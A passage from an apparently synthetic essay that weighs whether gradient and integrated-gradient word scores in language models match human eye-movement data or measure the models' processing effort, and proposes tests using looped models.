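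*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a different explanation, which matters more for word scores. It derives the bias mathematically from the transformer's design and finds it in the gradients of untrained models. During the first 100 training steps, the dip in the middle became deeper relative to the end. If this is right, gradient-based scores may be lower in the middle of a long prompt whatever the text is about, and a pale middle section in a heatmap could reflect the position of the words.

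### Do word scores match eye movements?

Word scores might resemble the effort of human readers even if they do not measure a model's own effort. *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing* by Nora Hollenstein and Lisa Beinborn (2021) did the most to suggest this. It compared how long readers fixated on words with gradient scores from BERT and other models. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* by Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024) describes the method as hiding each word of a sentence in turn, taking the gradient of the correct word's score with respect to every token, and adding up the L2 norms. The scores therefore show which words help a model fill gaps, and the method uses no prompt or answer.

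Hollenstein and Beinborn concluded that these scores match reading times better than attention weights do. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, found the same correlation, 0.68, for BERT's gradient scores on sentences that 12 people had read. But the attention weights in BERT's first layer had a correlation of 0.69, and a method that traces attention through all the layers reached 0.74. The advantage of gradients evidently depends on how one extracts the attention weights.

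Wu and colleagues objected that a model filling gaps is doing quite a different task from a person judging a film review. They used eye-movement recordings from the ZuCo dataset, in which people rated the sentiment of film reviews or looked for relations between people and places. The models did the same tasks, and each word's score was the L1 norm of the gradient for the correct answer.

De Langis and Kang's study is the only one of these comparisons to use integrated gradients. Twenty people read 90 short texts that were polite, impolite, positive or negative. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers told readers which style to expect and sometimes showed them a text in the opposite style. They compared the readers' eye movements with integrated gradients scores from a version of BERT trained to recognise style, and with words that other people had highlighted as important to the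 style.

| Study | Model | Score | Correlation with eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouratidi and Poesio, normal reading | BERT | gradient norm | 0.68 |
| Mouratidi and Poesio, normal reading | Llama 3.1 8B | gradient norm | 0.27 |
| Wu and colleagues, film reviews | BERT | gradient norm | 0.61 |
| Wu and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2 large | gradient norm | 0.55 |
| De Langis and Kang, style | BERT | integrated gradients | mostly near 0 |

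De Langis and Kang's results provide no evidence that integrated gradients and human readers pick out the same words, although the two researchers see some common ground between readers and the model. They marked every stretch of text above the median as important, then calculated the overlap between methods, which is the text marked by all the methods being compared as a share of the text marked by at least one. Eye movements had an overlap of 0.26 to 0.31 with integrated gradients and with the human highlights. If two methods each mark a random half of the text, both will mark a quarter of it and at least one will mark three quarters, so the expected overlap is 1/3, slightly above the reported figures. For all three methods together, chance would give 1/7, or 0.14, and the study found 0.05 to 0.06.

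One of their examples suggests why. In "Thank you for your kind comment", people asked to highlight politeness chose "thank you", but readers' eyes went to "your kind comment". "Thank you" is a strong clue to politeness but is very easy to read.

#### Larger language models

Agreement is weaker for the kind of model that answers prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.27 in normal reading and 0.18 when people were looking for a particular relation. The procedure may have lowered these figures. Mouratidi and Poesio used every word of the sentence in turn as the prediction target and averaged the scores, but in a left-to-right model a word can affect only the predictions that come after it. In a 20-word sentence, the first word can therefore receive a score from nearly every target and the last word from hardly any, however long people look at them.

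Attention weights show a similar gap between types of model. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that attention in BERT matched the eye movements of people reading chatbot answers better than attention in Llama, Mistral and Phi models did. Llama 2 was a closer match than Llama 3 and 3.1. *CogSteer* (2024) compared eye movements with the internal representations of GPT-2 and Llama 2 and found the strongest correlations in the middle layers. These correlations are evidence about what information the layers store, which may include a word's length or frequency, but not about how much a word influences the answer.

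#### Why a high correlation would not be enough

Two quantities can agree because a third one affects both. If reading time and word scores each depend on word length and have no other connection, the correlation between them is

$$r_{\text{time, score}} = r_{\text{time, length}} \times r_{\text{score, length}}$$

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found 0.43 for the first factor. If the second were 0.6, the product would be 0.26, about the same as the figure for Llama 3.1 8B.

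The second factor may well be large, because the scores depend partly on word length. Wu and colleagues add up the norms of a word's pieces, and norms are never negative, so a long word with four pieces tends to get a high score. People also take longer to read long words. This would explain why even an untrained BERT model with random weights had a correlation of 0.24 on film reviews.

Word length explains only part of the correlation. Training raised BERT's correlation from 0.24 to 0.61, and Mouratidi and Poesio found that BERT's scores improved predictions of eye movements even after they controlled for word length, frequency, surprisal and whether the word was a function word. BERT therefore learns something related to what slows readers down. This could be a general tendency to respond more to informative words, which many processes would share.

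Wu and colleagues found no clear relation between a reader's accuracy on the task and how well their eye movements matched BERT's scores. Two models that were more accurate than the basic version of BERT also matched people less well. If the match reflected good reading, more accurate readers and models should have shown closer agreement. Averaging over readers also made the agreement look stronger. The correlation was 0.61 for average fixation times but only 0.41 for individual readers.

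### What would justify talk of effort

None of these studies compares word scores with a measure of the model's own processing. Looped models make this comparison possible because the number of passes they use for each token measures processing without relying on gradients. A researcher could give a looped model several hundred prompts with known answers, compute integrated gradients scores for those answers, and record the number of passes for each word. As in the research on surprisal, the researcher could first predict the number of passes from word length, frequency, position and surprisal, then add the word scores as a predictor and check whether predictions improve on new prompts.

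An intervention would make a correlation more convincing. The researcher could stop processing the high-scoring words after two passes, do the same for low-scoring words that normally need just as many passes, and compare how much worse the answers get. If stopping early harmed the answers more for the high-scoring words, the scores would at least identify the words for which extra computation improves the answers.

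The test needs prompts with the question first as well as prompts with the question last. When the question comes last, the number of passes for the earlier words cannot depend on it, so a word's score for one particular answer can't measure effort, though at best its average score over many questions could. When the question comes first, the model can process the relevant words differently. If "Lyon" takes five passes after both "What is Leila's job?" and "Where does Leila work?", but its score rises from 0 after the first question to 3 after the second, the score measures relevance to the question and not effort.
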